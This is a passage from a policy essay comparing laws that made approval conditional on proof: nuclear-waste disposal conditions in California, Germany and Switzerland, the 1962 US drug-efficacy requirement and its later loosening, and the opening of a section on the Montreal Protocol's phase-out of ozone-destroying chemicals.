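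The Court accepted this explanation without inquiring into the legislators' actual motives. The majority observed that legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and that a state could in any case refuse nuclear plants one by one on economic grounds. Two justices, Blackmun and Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state could turn down nuclear power for any reason, including fear of a meltdown. Tarlock (1983), a law professor, also accepted the outcome but criticised the Court for giving so little guidance on where federal power ends.

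The ruling upheld the law but limited its use as a safety measure. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the appeals court's reading that the state asked only whether an approved disposal method existed and left its quality to the federal government. California's commission would have had to treat federal approval of a mediocre repository the same as approval of an excellent one, and it could not send reactor owners back to drill more holes, as the Swedish cabinet could.

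It is also uncertain how many reactors the law stopped. The trial court found that the utilities would revive their plans if the courts struck down the waste condition and some related provisions. But the utilities told the Supreme Court in a brief that they would not try again unless the courts also struck down most of the state's certification system. A new plant took 12 to 14 years to plan and build, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one before filing its first notice with the state. Reactor orders were also falling sharply across the country, so the waste condition was probably one of several obstacles.

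### The federal search for a repository

The federal government worked extensively on a repository in these years, but failed. In 1977 GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported that the program lacked demonstrated ways to dispose of high-level waste safely, regulatory criteria, a settled understanding of the geology and public consent, and that the official schedules were too optimistic. President Carter's Interagency Review Group on Nuclear Waste Management published a draft plan in October 1978. At the end of its 1982 session, Congress passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which required the Department of Energy to find sites for permanent repositories and the utilities to pay for the work.

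The department examined nine sites and cut them to three for detailed study (Rampal, policy brief, 2026). In 1987 Congress, citing the cost, ordered it to continue with only one, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. Nevada fought the project for decades. The department applied for a licence in June 2008 and moved to withdraw the application in March 2010 (GAO, *Commercial Nuclear Waste*, 2011). NRC staff nevertheless finished their technical review by early 2015. They concluded that the repository would meet the long-term safety limits, but that the department still lacked the land and water rights it needed. This review is the closest the country has come to the approval California's law requires.

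The first Trump administration asked for money to revive the project three years in a row, and Congress refused each time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Nobody has asked for money to revive it since. The law still allows no other site for commercial spent fuel. About 99,000 tons of that fuel sits at 75 places in 33 states, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), a notice for a House hearing.

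The Department of Energy is now looking for states willing to host sites for work on the nuclear fuel cycle, including storage. It named five candidates in July 2026 (Department of Energy, *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses Contenders Announced*, 2026). On 3 December, *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* (Patel, 2026) reported that those three would start drafting agreements. *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station 2026 Report* (Office of Representative Mike Levin, 2026) points out that Congress must amend the 1982 Act before anyone can build.

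California's law deserves very little credit for this. The best evidence for its influence is that House members removed a clause from the Senate's version of the 1982 Act. The clause would have declared that the Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal method, which would have ended California's ban immediately. The bill's manager said they removed it to avoid overriding the states. Lawmakers therefore knew about laws like California's, and the Supreme Court thought that one of the Act's purposes seemed to be persuading states to resume licensing.

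But Congress had stronger reasons to act. The country had about 8,000 tonnes of spent fuel in pools designed for short-term storage, the reprocessing that was supposed to empty them had not begun, and government studies warned that operating reactors might have to shut down. Every state with a reactor faced these problems. The federal programme that GAO criticised in 1977 was already under way, and none of the official accounts attributes any research to California's condition.

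The NRC had the power to apply similar pressure nationally. In 1977 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked it to stop licensing reactors until it had determined that permanent disposal was possible. The NRC refused, citing progress toward repositories and the availability of interim storage. A national halt would have hurt the whole industry, and through it the federal officials who were promoting nuclear power, whereas California's ban did little harm to either.

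The 1982 Act later required the Department of Energy to start collecting spent fuel in 1998. When it did not, the utilities sued and won billions of dollars in damages. The department does not pay these damages from its own budget, even though it caused the delay. They come out of a general federal fund for court judgments.

### California's ban in 2026

The commission has never found that the condition is met, and nobody has proposed a new plant in California since the law passed, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2647* (2026). The state's electricity customers have paid billions toward a repository that does not exist, according to the same analysis. Finland's licence of October 2026 does not satisfy the condition, because the approval has to come from a United States agency.

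In February 2026, Democratic Assembly member Lisa Calderon and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would have partly lifted the ban by letting the state approve reactor types the federal government had licensed since 2005 (Bloomberg Government, *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch*, 2026). Days before its first hearing in April, the bill was amended to order a study instead, according to Davis Vanguard (2026). Both houses passed it in August, and the governor announced on 30 September that he had signed it (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

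The new law leaves the ban in place but gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess what new reactors could contribute to the state's electricity supply, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 2647* (2026). The August text of the bill, on GovBuddy, also calls for recommended changes to the two sections that contain the ban.

Opponents fought even the study. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, argues that the 1976 law already allows the ban to end once someone can dispose of the waste. Others quoted the 1983 ruling to the legislature, arguing that nobody can estimate the cost of nuclear power until the federal government settles on a disposal method. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026) records both this argument and Calderon's complaint that, because of the ban, state agencies left new reactors out of their 2021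 plans for clean electricity. If Calderon is right, a ban meant to last until more was known also discouraged the state from finding out more.

### Germany's plans and contracts

The West German government wanted to keep building reactors, and it meant its waste rule to make that easier to defend. An August 1976 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act required reactor owners to have their spent fuel reprocessed, and let them bury it directly only if reprocessing was impracticable or too expensive. The federal government became responsible for building the final repository. In May 1977 the federal and state leaders agreed that licensing authorities should ask every owner for proof of *Entsorgungsvorsorge*, meaning provision made in advance for the waste.

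German judges enforced the link between reactor construction and waste disposal before ministers did. Construction of the Brokdorf reactor, on the lower Elbe, began in October 1976 amid large protests, and an administrative court in Schleswig stopped the work that December. In 1977 the courts kept the halt in place because there was still no adequate provision for the waste, and the site stood idle until early 1981.

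In response, the industry proposed a single large complex that would reprocess 1,400 tonnes of spent fuel a year, more than West Germany's reactors then produced, and bury the waste in a salt dome underneath. In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony, chose Gorleben, a village close to the East German border, as the site. Two years later he invited critics and supporters from several countries to a week of hearings, which coincided with the Three Mile Island accident. In May 1979 he declared the reprocessing plant politically impossible, but he let exploration of the salt dome continue.

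That should have left the owners unable to meet the test, but federal and state leaders changed it. The principles they published in 1980 required an owner to show where the spent fuel from the next six years of operation would go. Storage space or a reprocessing contract with a French or British company was enough, and exploration at Gorleben counted as progress toward a repository. Brokdorf's builders resumed work in 1981, and the reactor started up in October 1986.

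The test gave the government a strong interest in keeping Gorleben as a candidate site, because giving it up would have put every reactor licence in question. In 1983 scientists at the federal institute then responsible for repositories drafted a recommendation to explore other sites as well. The final report, completed after a meeting with ministry officials, did not include it. A parliamentary inquiry into Gorleben began in 2010 and ended three years later with the parties divided over whether anyone had acted improperly.

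Engineers sank two shafts and dug several kilometres of tunnel at Gorleben, at a cost of well over a billion euros, before the government stopped exploration for good in 2012. A 2013 law restarted the search across the whole country. In 2020 the federal waste company listed 90 areas worth further study and excluded Gorleben on geological grounds. Workers have since begun to refill the mine with the salt dug out of it. The law set a target of choosing a site by 2031, but the company has since said it cannot finish before 2046. Germany shut its last reactors in April 2023, and its spent fuel is in storage halls above ground.

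Although engineers learned about salt from the work at Gorleben, the rule never required anyone to show that the site would work. The industry also designed casks for burying spent fuel directly and built a pilot plant to fill them, but the plant never packed any spent fuel. The owners could easily meet their obligations with contracts, and the government judged its own progress on the rest.

### Switzerland's guarantee

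The Swiss parliament passed a revision of the atomic law in October 1978. A rival popular initiative failed narrowly in February 1979, with 51 per cent against, and in May more than two thirds of voters approved the revision. It required assurance of permanent, safe waste disposal for any new reactor. The federal energy department also required the owners of already licensed reactors to present a project that guaranteed safe disposal by the end of 1985, or their operating licences would lapse.

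The reactor owners called their response Projekt Gewähr, after the German word for guarantee. Nagra, a waste company that the owners and the federal government had founded in 1972, before the rule, did the work. The rule gave Nagra a deadline. It began a series of deep boreholes in northern Switzerland in 1982 and opened an underground laboratory in the granite at Grimsel, in the Alps, two years later.

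It submitted the project in January 1985. The design resembled KBS-1, Sweden's plan for disposing of waste from reprocessing. Workers would put blocks of glass containing the waste into thick steel canisters, surround them with bentonite clay and bury them in crystalline rock about 1,200 metres down.

In June 1988 the Swiss government accepted that a repository of this design would be safe in rock with the properties Nagra assumed, but not that Nagra had found a large enough body of such rock. The boreholes had shown that faults cut up the crystalline basement and that a deep trough of younger sediment ran through the middle of the region. The Swedish cabinet had raised the same objection in 1978 and withdrawn it eight months later, after the drilling at Sternö. The Swiss government let the reactors keep running but told Nagra to continue its search and to study sedimentary rock as well.

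Nagra turned to Opalinus Clay, a claystone about 175 million years old and roughly 100 metres thick in the area of interest. Water hardly moves through it, so dissolved substances spread mainly by diffusion. Cracks tend to close as the clay swells. Researchers from several countries have tested it in a laboratory at Mont Terri since 1996. Nagra surveyed an area north of Zurich with seismic waves, drilled a borehole at Benken and submitted a new demonstration in December 2002. This one covered spent fuel as well as reprocessing waste. The government accepted it in June 2006, more than twenty years after the original deadline.

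Nagra did not propose a site until 2022, when it chose Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich. It applied for a general licence in November 2024, and the authorities are reviewing the application. The government expects to decide around the end of the decade. Parliament must then approve the decision, which may also go to a referendum. Nagra does not plan to bury high-level waste before about 2060.

Switzerland never carried out its threat to the licences, and nobody can say whether it would have. It has not completed any reactor begun after the rule, but waste was not the main reason. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of the most contested project, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, and the project ended in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl disaster.

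### The four laws side by side

| | Who had to prove what | Who judged | What was at stake during the wait | Research that followed | What was built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 1977 | Reactor owners: how and where they could store the waste with absolute safety | The cabinet | Two finished reactors, four under construction | A crash project, then decades of work on canisters, clay and rock under a milder law | Six reactors; a repository under construction |
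| California, 1976 | The federal government: an approved, demonstrated disposal method | State Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | Plans for future plants | None traceable to the law; federal work at Yucca Mountain had other causes | The four exempt reactors; no repository |
| West Germany, 1976–77 | Reactor owners: provision for spent fuel. Federal government: a repository | Licensing authorities and courts | Reactors under construction, chiefly Brokdorf | Exploration of one salt dome; casks for direct burial | Brokdorf and other reactors; storage halls; a mine at Gorleben, now abandoned |
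| Switzerland, 1978 | Reactor owners: a project that guaranteed permanent, safe disposal | The federal government | Licences of existing reactors | Deep boreholes, two underground laboratories, a change of rock | No reactor begun under the rule; a repository at the application stage |

Sweden and Switzerland had almost the same test, and the first answer in each country had the same gap, but the Swiss government held out for better evidence. One likely reason is that refusing had more immediate consequences in Sweden. Two finished Swedish reactors earned nothing while ministers argued over boreholes, which gave the new government a strong reason to settle. In Switzerland the reactors were already running, so a half-rejection closed nothing and Nagra had time to change its choice of rock. But owners of running reactors have little reason to hurry, and Nagra took fourteen years to give a second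 answer. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Switzerland's practice of putting nuclear questions to a vote may also have made its ministers more careful.

The German and Swiss cases fit the view that Sweden's Stipulation Act encouraged direct burial by accepting it as an equal alternative to reprocessing. German law put reprocessing first until 1994, and the Swiss project of 1985 still assumed it. Neither country had a law that treated the two options equally, and neither produced anything like the detailed copper design that the Swedish reactor owners published in 1978. However, the United States turned toward direct burial in the late 1970s without such a rule, after President Carter had halted commercial reprocessing over fears that the separated plutonium would spread nuclear weapons.

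## Did requiring proof that drugs work improve them or only delay them?

Requiring proof that drugs work both improved them and delayed them. Because of the 1962 law that required it, doctors now know far more reliably which drugs work. Companies also took longer to bring drugs to patients and introduced fewer of them, though economists still dispute how much of that the law caused. The requirement did less to make drugs safer, because much of the safety gain came from other rules introduced with it. Some proposals to regulate AI are modeled on drug approval.

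### A scandal about harm and a law about effectiveness

Congress first required evidence of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. A company had to file this evidence with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it did not have to show that the drug worked. If the agency did not object, the company could start selling the drug 60 days later. Drug makers routinely sent new medicines to doctors and asked them to "try them out" on patients, according to the FDA.

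Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on drug prices in 1959 and later proposed price controls. His bill had little chance until the summer of 1962, when Americans learned about thalidomide. Doctors in Europe had prescribed the sedative widely, including to pregnant women with morning sickness, and it caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had kept asking for more data until the company withdrew its application, according to Global Health NOW. But about 20,000 American patients had already taken the drug in an unregulated trial, and the FDA linked it to 17 infants born with deformities.

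Both houses passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that October. The bill no longer included Kefauver's price controls, according to the FDA. The new law ended the 60-day rule, so a company could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected in time. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective before selling it, obtain informed consent from trial subjects, and report serious side effects after the drug went on sale.

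The requirement to prove that drugs worked had little to do with what went wrong with thalidomide. Kelsey had already used the 1938 law to keep thalidomide off the US market. Thalidomide was also an effective sedative, so its maker could probably have proved that it worked. Kefauver wanted people to stop paying for drugs that did nothing, and the thalidomide disaster won him enough votes to pass the requirement.

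### What counts as proof

The law requires "substantial evidence", which it defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The investigations must allow such experts to conclude fairly that the drug "will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". According to FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the purpose is to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. If a doctor gives a new pill to ten patients and eight recover, the doctor cannot tell whether the pill helped, because eight might have recovered without it.

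A randomised trial solves this problem by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. The groups then differ only by chance and in the treatment they receive. If neither patients nor doctors know who got which treatment, their hopes cannot bias the results. The FDA's rules do not require randomisation, and they allow comparisons with past patients in some circumstances. But companies adopted randomised trials because they are usually the surest way to satisfy the agency.

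Randomised trials predated the American law requiring proof that drugs work, just as a Swedish commission had outlined burying nuclear waste in bedrock before the Stipulation Act. British researchers had published a well-known randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948. Before the American law, according to the FDA, testing standards were largely voluntary and set by bodies such as the American Medical Association's Council on Drugs. The law gave companies a commercial reason to pay for randomised trials, and Global Health NOW describes an "explosion" in their number.

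Companies could also no longer test drugs on people without telling anyone. Under rules that took effect in 1963, a company must first send the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and study plan. Today it must also wait 30 days before starting, during which the agency can stop the trial. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) proposed a pilot programme to shorten the stage before human trials, and estimated that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the data the agency needs.

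For decades the FDA generally read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two successful trials, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. A second trial makes it much less likely that a useless drug will pass by luck. Companies conventionally design a trial to give such a drug a 1-in-40 chance of passing, so its chance of passing two independent trials is 1 in 1,600. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the example of 10,000 inert substances, of which 250 would pass one trial and about 6 would pass two.

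A second trial also rejects some working drugs. Suppose companies test 1,000 candidates, of which 100 work, and each trial detects a working drug nine times out of ten. One trial passes 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so a fifth of the approved drugs do nothing. Two trials pass 81 working drugs and, on average, fewer than one useless one. The second trial therefore removes about 22 useless drugs but also rejects nine working ones.

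If half the candidates work, however, a single trial passes 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones, and a second trial would lose 45 of the working drugs to remove those 12. So the case for two trials is strongest where most candidates fail. That case also depends on the trials being independent, since two trials with the same flaw can both mislead. The FDA notes in its draft that two trials of different design may be more persuasive than two identical ones.

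### Going back over the old drugs

The 1962 law also covered drugs that the FDA had approved for safety alone since 1938. The agency asked the National Academy of Sciences to review more than 3,400 of them, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Expert panels assessed each claimed use, and the FDA then made its own decision. Its findings also applied to an even larger number of similar products that companies had sold without approval.

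By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still undecided. Doctors had prescribed the ineffective products, nearly a third of the total, for years without discovering that they didn't work. This is the best evidence that the requirement improved knowledge of which drugs worked.

Companies resisted, and Upjohn went to court over Panalba, a popular drug containing two antibiotics that the panels had judged ineffective as a combination. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success alone was not substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA defined a well-controlled study that year, and the Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in 1973.

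Some of the reviews lasted half a century. On 27 May 2026, the FDA published its final decision on a group of combined oestrogen and androgen products, in a case first docketed in 1976. Five proceedings remain open, including one on amphetamines. The agency lets a drug stay on the market while its case is open, so a company with a weak product earns money from every year of delay. New drugs had to meet the same standard of evidence, but their makers earned nothing from them until they met it.

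### Whether the drugs became safer

An ineffective drug can still harm people. Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics, exposed patients to the side effects of both when one might have been enough, and a patient who takes an ineffective drug may go without one that works. Removing such products made medicine safer even though nobody redesigned a drug. The FDA also needs proof of effectiveness to judge safety, because it weighs a drug's harms against its benefits.

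But a trial large enough to show a benefit may be too small to reveal a rare harm. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000 and a company tests its drug on 3,000 people, the chance of seeing even one case is about 26 per cent, and a single case would look like a coincidence. The FDA's draft warns that trials sufficient to prove effectiveness may include too few people, or treat them too briefly, to show that a drug is safe.

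Merck proved that its painkiller Vioxx relieved pain, and the FDA approved it in 1999. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004 after a trial of whether it also prevented growths in the colon showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Proof that Vioxx worked did not protect patients from this harm, though a controlled trial eventually exposed it. The rules requiring permission before human trials and reports of side effects address safety more directly, and they could have existed without a requirement to prove that drugs work.

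### What Peltzman counted

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. He counted the new drugs introduced each year, separating *new chemical entities*, whose active compound nobody had sold before, from other new products, mostly new combinations of existing drugs.

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
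| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

Introductions of new chemical entities fell from an average of 42 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before 1962, using the size of the drug market to predict the number of new drugs. The model predicted that introductions would stay near their old level, and he attributed the shortfall to the law.

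He then estimated the value of the missing drugs from the demand for earlier new drugs, assuming that the amount people will pay for a drug measures what it is worth to them. The law had also saved patients money by reducing their spending on ineffective drugs, but he found that the loss from the missing drugs was much larger. He put the net cost to patients at about $250 million to $350 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases.

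According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Peltzman also compared the benefit of preventing a typical drug disaster, such as thalidomide, with the harm of the two extra years of required testing needed to prevent it. He found that the harm was greater, because the testing would also delay useful drugs by two years.

The study became a standard example of regulation with unintended costs, and Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* treats it as a step towards Peltzman's general theory of regulation. The political scientist David Seidman described the "exceedingly chilly reception" that such cost-benefit studies met among policymakers, and noted that the studies depend on values people may not share. Economists also disputed the paper, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins commented on it in the same journal in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975).

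The valuation is the weakest step because it treats spending as a measure of benefit, which assumes that doctors and patients could already tell which drugs worked. If they could, the law would hardly have been necessary. The Drug Efficacy Study found that they had been buying more than a thousand products that did not work. Reason predicted that the FDA's defenders would attack this assumption of consumer sovereignty, and the defenders had good evidence against it.

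The number of missing drugs is also uncertain, because annual introductions peaked in 1959 and were already falling when the law passed. The four-year averages hide this. Part of the later fall was intended, since new drugs other than new chemical entities were mainly combinations, and the expert panels were especially sceptical of those. But introductions of new chemical entities also fell by more than half and stayed low for years, and none of these objections removes the whole effect.

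### The drug lag and the case for a trusted regulator

By the mid-1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", in which American patients waited years for medicines that Europeans could already buy. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Development time had grown from a couple of years to most of a decade.

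Practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in the United States, shows why the argument was hard to settle. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist and leading critic of the FDA, estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. Later trials confirmed that drugs of its type reduce deaths after heart attacks. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

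Britain did not legally require proof of effectiveness until 1971, yet the number of new drugs per pound of research spending fell there too. During the 1960s it fell roughly threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. Something other than the American law was therefore making drugs harder to find, perhaps because the easy discoveries had already been made. The larger American fall suggests that the law made the decline considerably worse.

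Some of the delay came from slow reviewing, not from the standard of evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend them on more reviewers. Review times fell from about two years or more to about one, though the agency still required controlled trials. In later decades American patients often got new drugs before patients in other countries.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argued that the FDA's power rests on its reputation with doctors, companies, scientists and politicians. Approving a harmful drug does damage to that reputation that is hard to repair, whereas few people notice when a good drug arrives late. This helps explain the agency's caution. Carpenter also found that FDA reviewers had begun asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, before the 1962 law required proof of it. If so, comparing the years before and after the law misstates its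 effect.

He also argues that requiring proof sustains the market. Suppose one drug in three works, and a working drug is worth $90 to a patient. If patients can't tell which drugs work, a sensible patient will pay at most $30. A company that needs $50 to cover the cost of a working drug will not make it, while sellers of cheap, useless drugs will stay. If a trusted agency certifies the working drugs, patients will pay up to $90 for them, and the company can enter the market. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, presents this as the main alternative to Peltzman's view that strict review raises costs and discourages innovation.

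Both effects can occur at once, so the question is which is larger for a given product. Carpenter's argument is strongest where buyers learn little from experience, as with a drug that lowers the risk of a stroke ten years from now. It also depends on people having reason to trust the agency. A study reported by Medical Xpress (2023) found 21 drugs that the FDA had approved even though a trial had missed a main goal. One of the study's researchers, Reshma Ramachandran of Yale, argued that the agency had to reassure the public that its approval meant a drug worked.

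### Approval first, confirmation later

In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the FDA introduced accelerated approval. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* explains that a company can win approval with a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement used to predict whether patients will benefit, such as tumour shrinkage. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial. Sales can begin years earlier, but part of the proof that the drug works comes afterwards.

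Sometimes the early evidence is right. The FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary point out that national cancer statistics later showed a sharp fall in deaths, and that Swedish data showed patients' life expectancy returning to normal.

A surrogate can also mislead badly. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. A randomised trial then compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. The drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular heartbeats. Of 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

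Confirmatory trials are meant to catch such mistakes, but companies have often been slow to run them. In 2021 the BMJ, a medical journal, found 24 treatments that had been on the market for more than five years without confirmation, and it asked the makers about their trials. According to SciTechDaily, six of the drugs had since had their status settled or postponed. For the other 18, only six manufacturers provided information on a relevant trial, and only four trials had begun recruiting patients. Pfizer sold celecoxib for a rare genetic disorder for 12 years before the FDA asked it to withdraw that use, because nobody had done the required trials.

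A company whose drug already has approval gains little from a confirmatory trial, which costs money and might end the drug's sales. In 2022 Congress responded by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The change does not cover regular approvals, which can also rely on surrogate endpoints but do not normally require a confirmatory trial. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reported a 2026 study of adult cancer drugs, which found that most approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals extending drugs to new uses on the basis of surrogates.

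### What the FDA requires in 2026

A company must still show substantial evidence of effectiveness and convince the FDA that its drug's benefits outweigh the risks, but the amount of evidence has changed. In 1997 Congress amended the law so that the agency could accept one controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which need not be a second trial. In practice, the FDA moved toward relying on single trials long before its official policy did. More than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single main trial, according to BioPharma Dive. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of supporting studies had fallen to one by 2017.

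In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. They argued that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, but that biologists can now often explain why a drug should work. A main trial costs between $30 million and $150 million, and they expected lower costs to bring more drugs. They also pointed out that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one.

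The FDA's draft guidance, which followed in June, describes two ways to qualify. A company can combine one sound trial with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or it can run one highly persuasive trial and support it with early-stage results. The draft also makes the 1-in-40 threshold flexible, so the agency may accept weaker statistical evidence for a rare and fatal disease and demand stronger evidence when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

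That flexibility fits the calculation for 1,000 candidates, in which a single trial is adequate if about half of them work but poor if only a tenth do. The policy's merit therefore depends on how well companies choose what to test, and Prasad and Makary did not estimate the share of candidates that work. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies previously had to justify omitting one.

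Critics question whether dropping the two-trial standard is legal and scientifically sound. Legal experts told STAT that it was unclear whether the FDA could abandon the standard altogether. One of them, Patricia Zettler, said that critics had already faulted the agency for relying on single trials too often. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only with exceptionally compelling results. In September 2026 their leaders opposed making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. Comments on the FDA's draft closed that month. The draft is not binding, and the 1997 statute has not changed.

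### Medical devices under lighter rules

Rogers's study of medical devices is the strongest recent evidence that relaxing approval can help. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, the riskiest kind, generally need clinical evidence, and approval costs an average of $75 million. Class II makers usually only have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Class I makers generally just register their facilities.

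Between 1980 and 2015 the FDA moved some types of medical device to a lower regulatory class. Rogers used patents, FDA records, injury reports and insurance claims to compare these types with similar ones that were not moved, before and after each change. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more likely that the change caused the later differences.

The FDA, on its own initiative, moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses. Patents and new device submissions rose by between 140 and 337 per cent, depending on the comparison group. New firms entered about seven times as often, though the earlier rate was only one every ten years per device type. The least experienced firms responded most. Peltzman's theory predicts this pattern. If Carpenter's market argument dominated here, entry should have fallen once certification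 became weaker.

The move from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on patenting but lowered the price of outpatient procedures that used the devices by 32 per cent. Reports of hospitalisations fell by 61 to 71 per cent relative to comparable devices. Rogers attributes this fall to lawsuits. FDA clearance had given many Class II makers a legal defence against injured patients, which they lost when their devices moved to Class I. Large firms, which had more to lose in court, improved safety the most. Safety did not change after a later round of moves in 2015, by which time the courts had already weakened the defence.

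The result for the higher-risk devices is less reassuring. Rogers found no statistically consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, which removed the most expensive requirements for clinical evidence, but the preferred estimate shows a sizeable increase in hospitalisations. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, Fiedler described the injury results for this group as mixed and somewhat noisy. With only twelve device types, the study could easily miss a real increase.

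The FDA also chose devices whose risks looked low, so the results do not apply to a randomly chosen device. Safety improved more for older device types. Rogers estimates that moving a device type to a lower class no longer adds risk once the type has been in use for about 30 years for Class III or 63 years for Class II. More than 80 per cent of Class III types have already passed 30 years. A new drug has little or no history of use, and its makers are still discovering how it can fail.

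Rogers measured invention, competition, prices and injuries, but not whether the devices worked. This omission matters little for contact lenses, because wearers can tell within minutes whether the lenses work. Patients taking a pill to prevent strokes cannot tell whether it works, so it has to be tested by comparing them with similar patients who do not take it.

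## Did phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals produce safer ones?

Phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) led to safer chemicals, at least for the ozone layer, because the replacements destroy little or no ozone. Rival companies shared the cost of testing whether the replacements would harm people. Many of the replacements warm the climate, however, so governments have since agreed to cut those too. The treaty was a phase-out, not a precondition, but the case is still a good test of whether the threat of regulation drives research, because the threat rose, faded and returned within about twelve years while the same firms considered the same few substitutes.

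### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers adopted them as refrigerants around 1930 because the gases then in use were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and they were cheap, so companies also put them into spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics.

CFCs were safe to use in a kitchen because they are stable, but that stability also makes them dangerous in the upper atmosphere. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. The chlorine then loses that atom to a loose oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that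 causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this theory in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Chlorine does the most damage there because it reacts on cloud particles that form only in very cold air.

The obvious remedy was to add hydrogen to the molecule. Other chemicals in the lower air react with the hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12, the usual refrigerant, with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine and so does not destroy ozone.

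### A cut that became a ban

Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industry had lobbied against a complete ban, and the negotiators settled for half. Later meetings tightened the terms and added other chemicals:

| Agreement | What the richer countries accepted |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve the use of CFCs by 1998; freeze halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers |
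| London, 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000; add two chlorinated solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996; limit HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide |
| Montreal, 1997 | End methyl bromide by 2005 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 |

Developing countries got later phase-out deadlines, including 2010 for CFCs, and a fund to help them pay for the switch. Members also had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, and they could extend the restrictions to goods made with CFCs. A producer therefore gained little by moving abroad, and a firm that invested in substitutes knew its competitors faced the same limits.

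### Research that followed the threat

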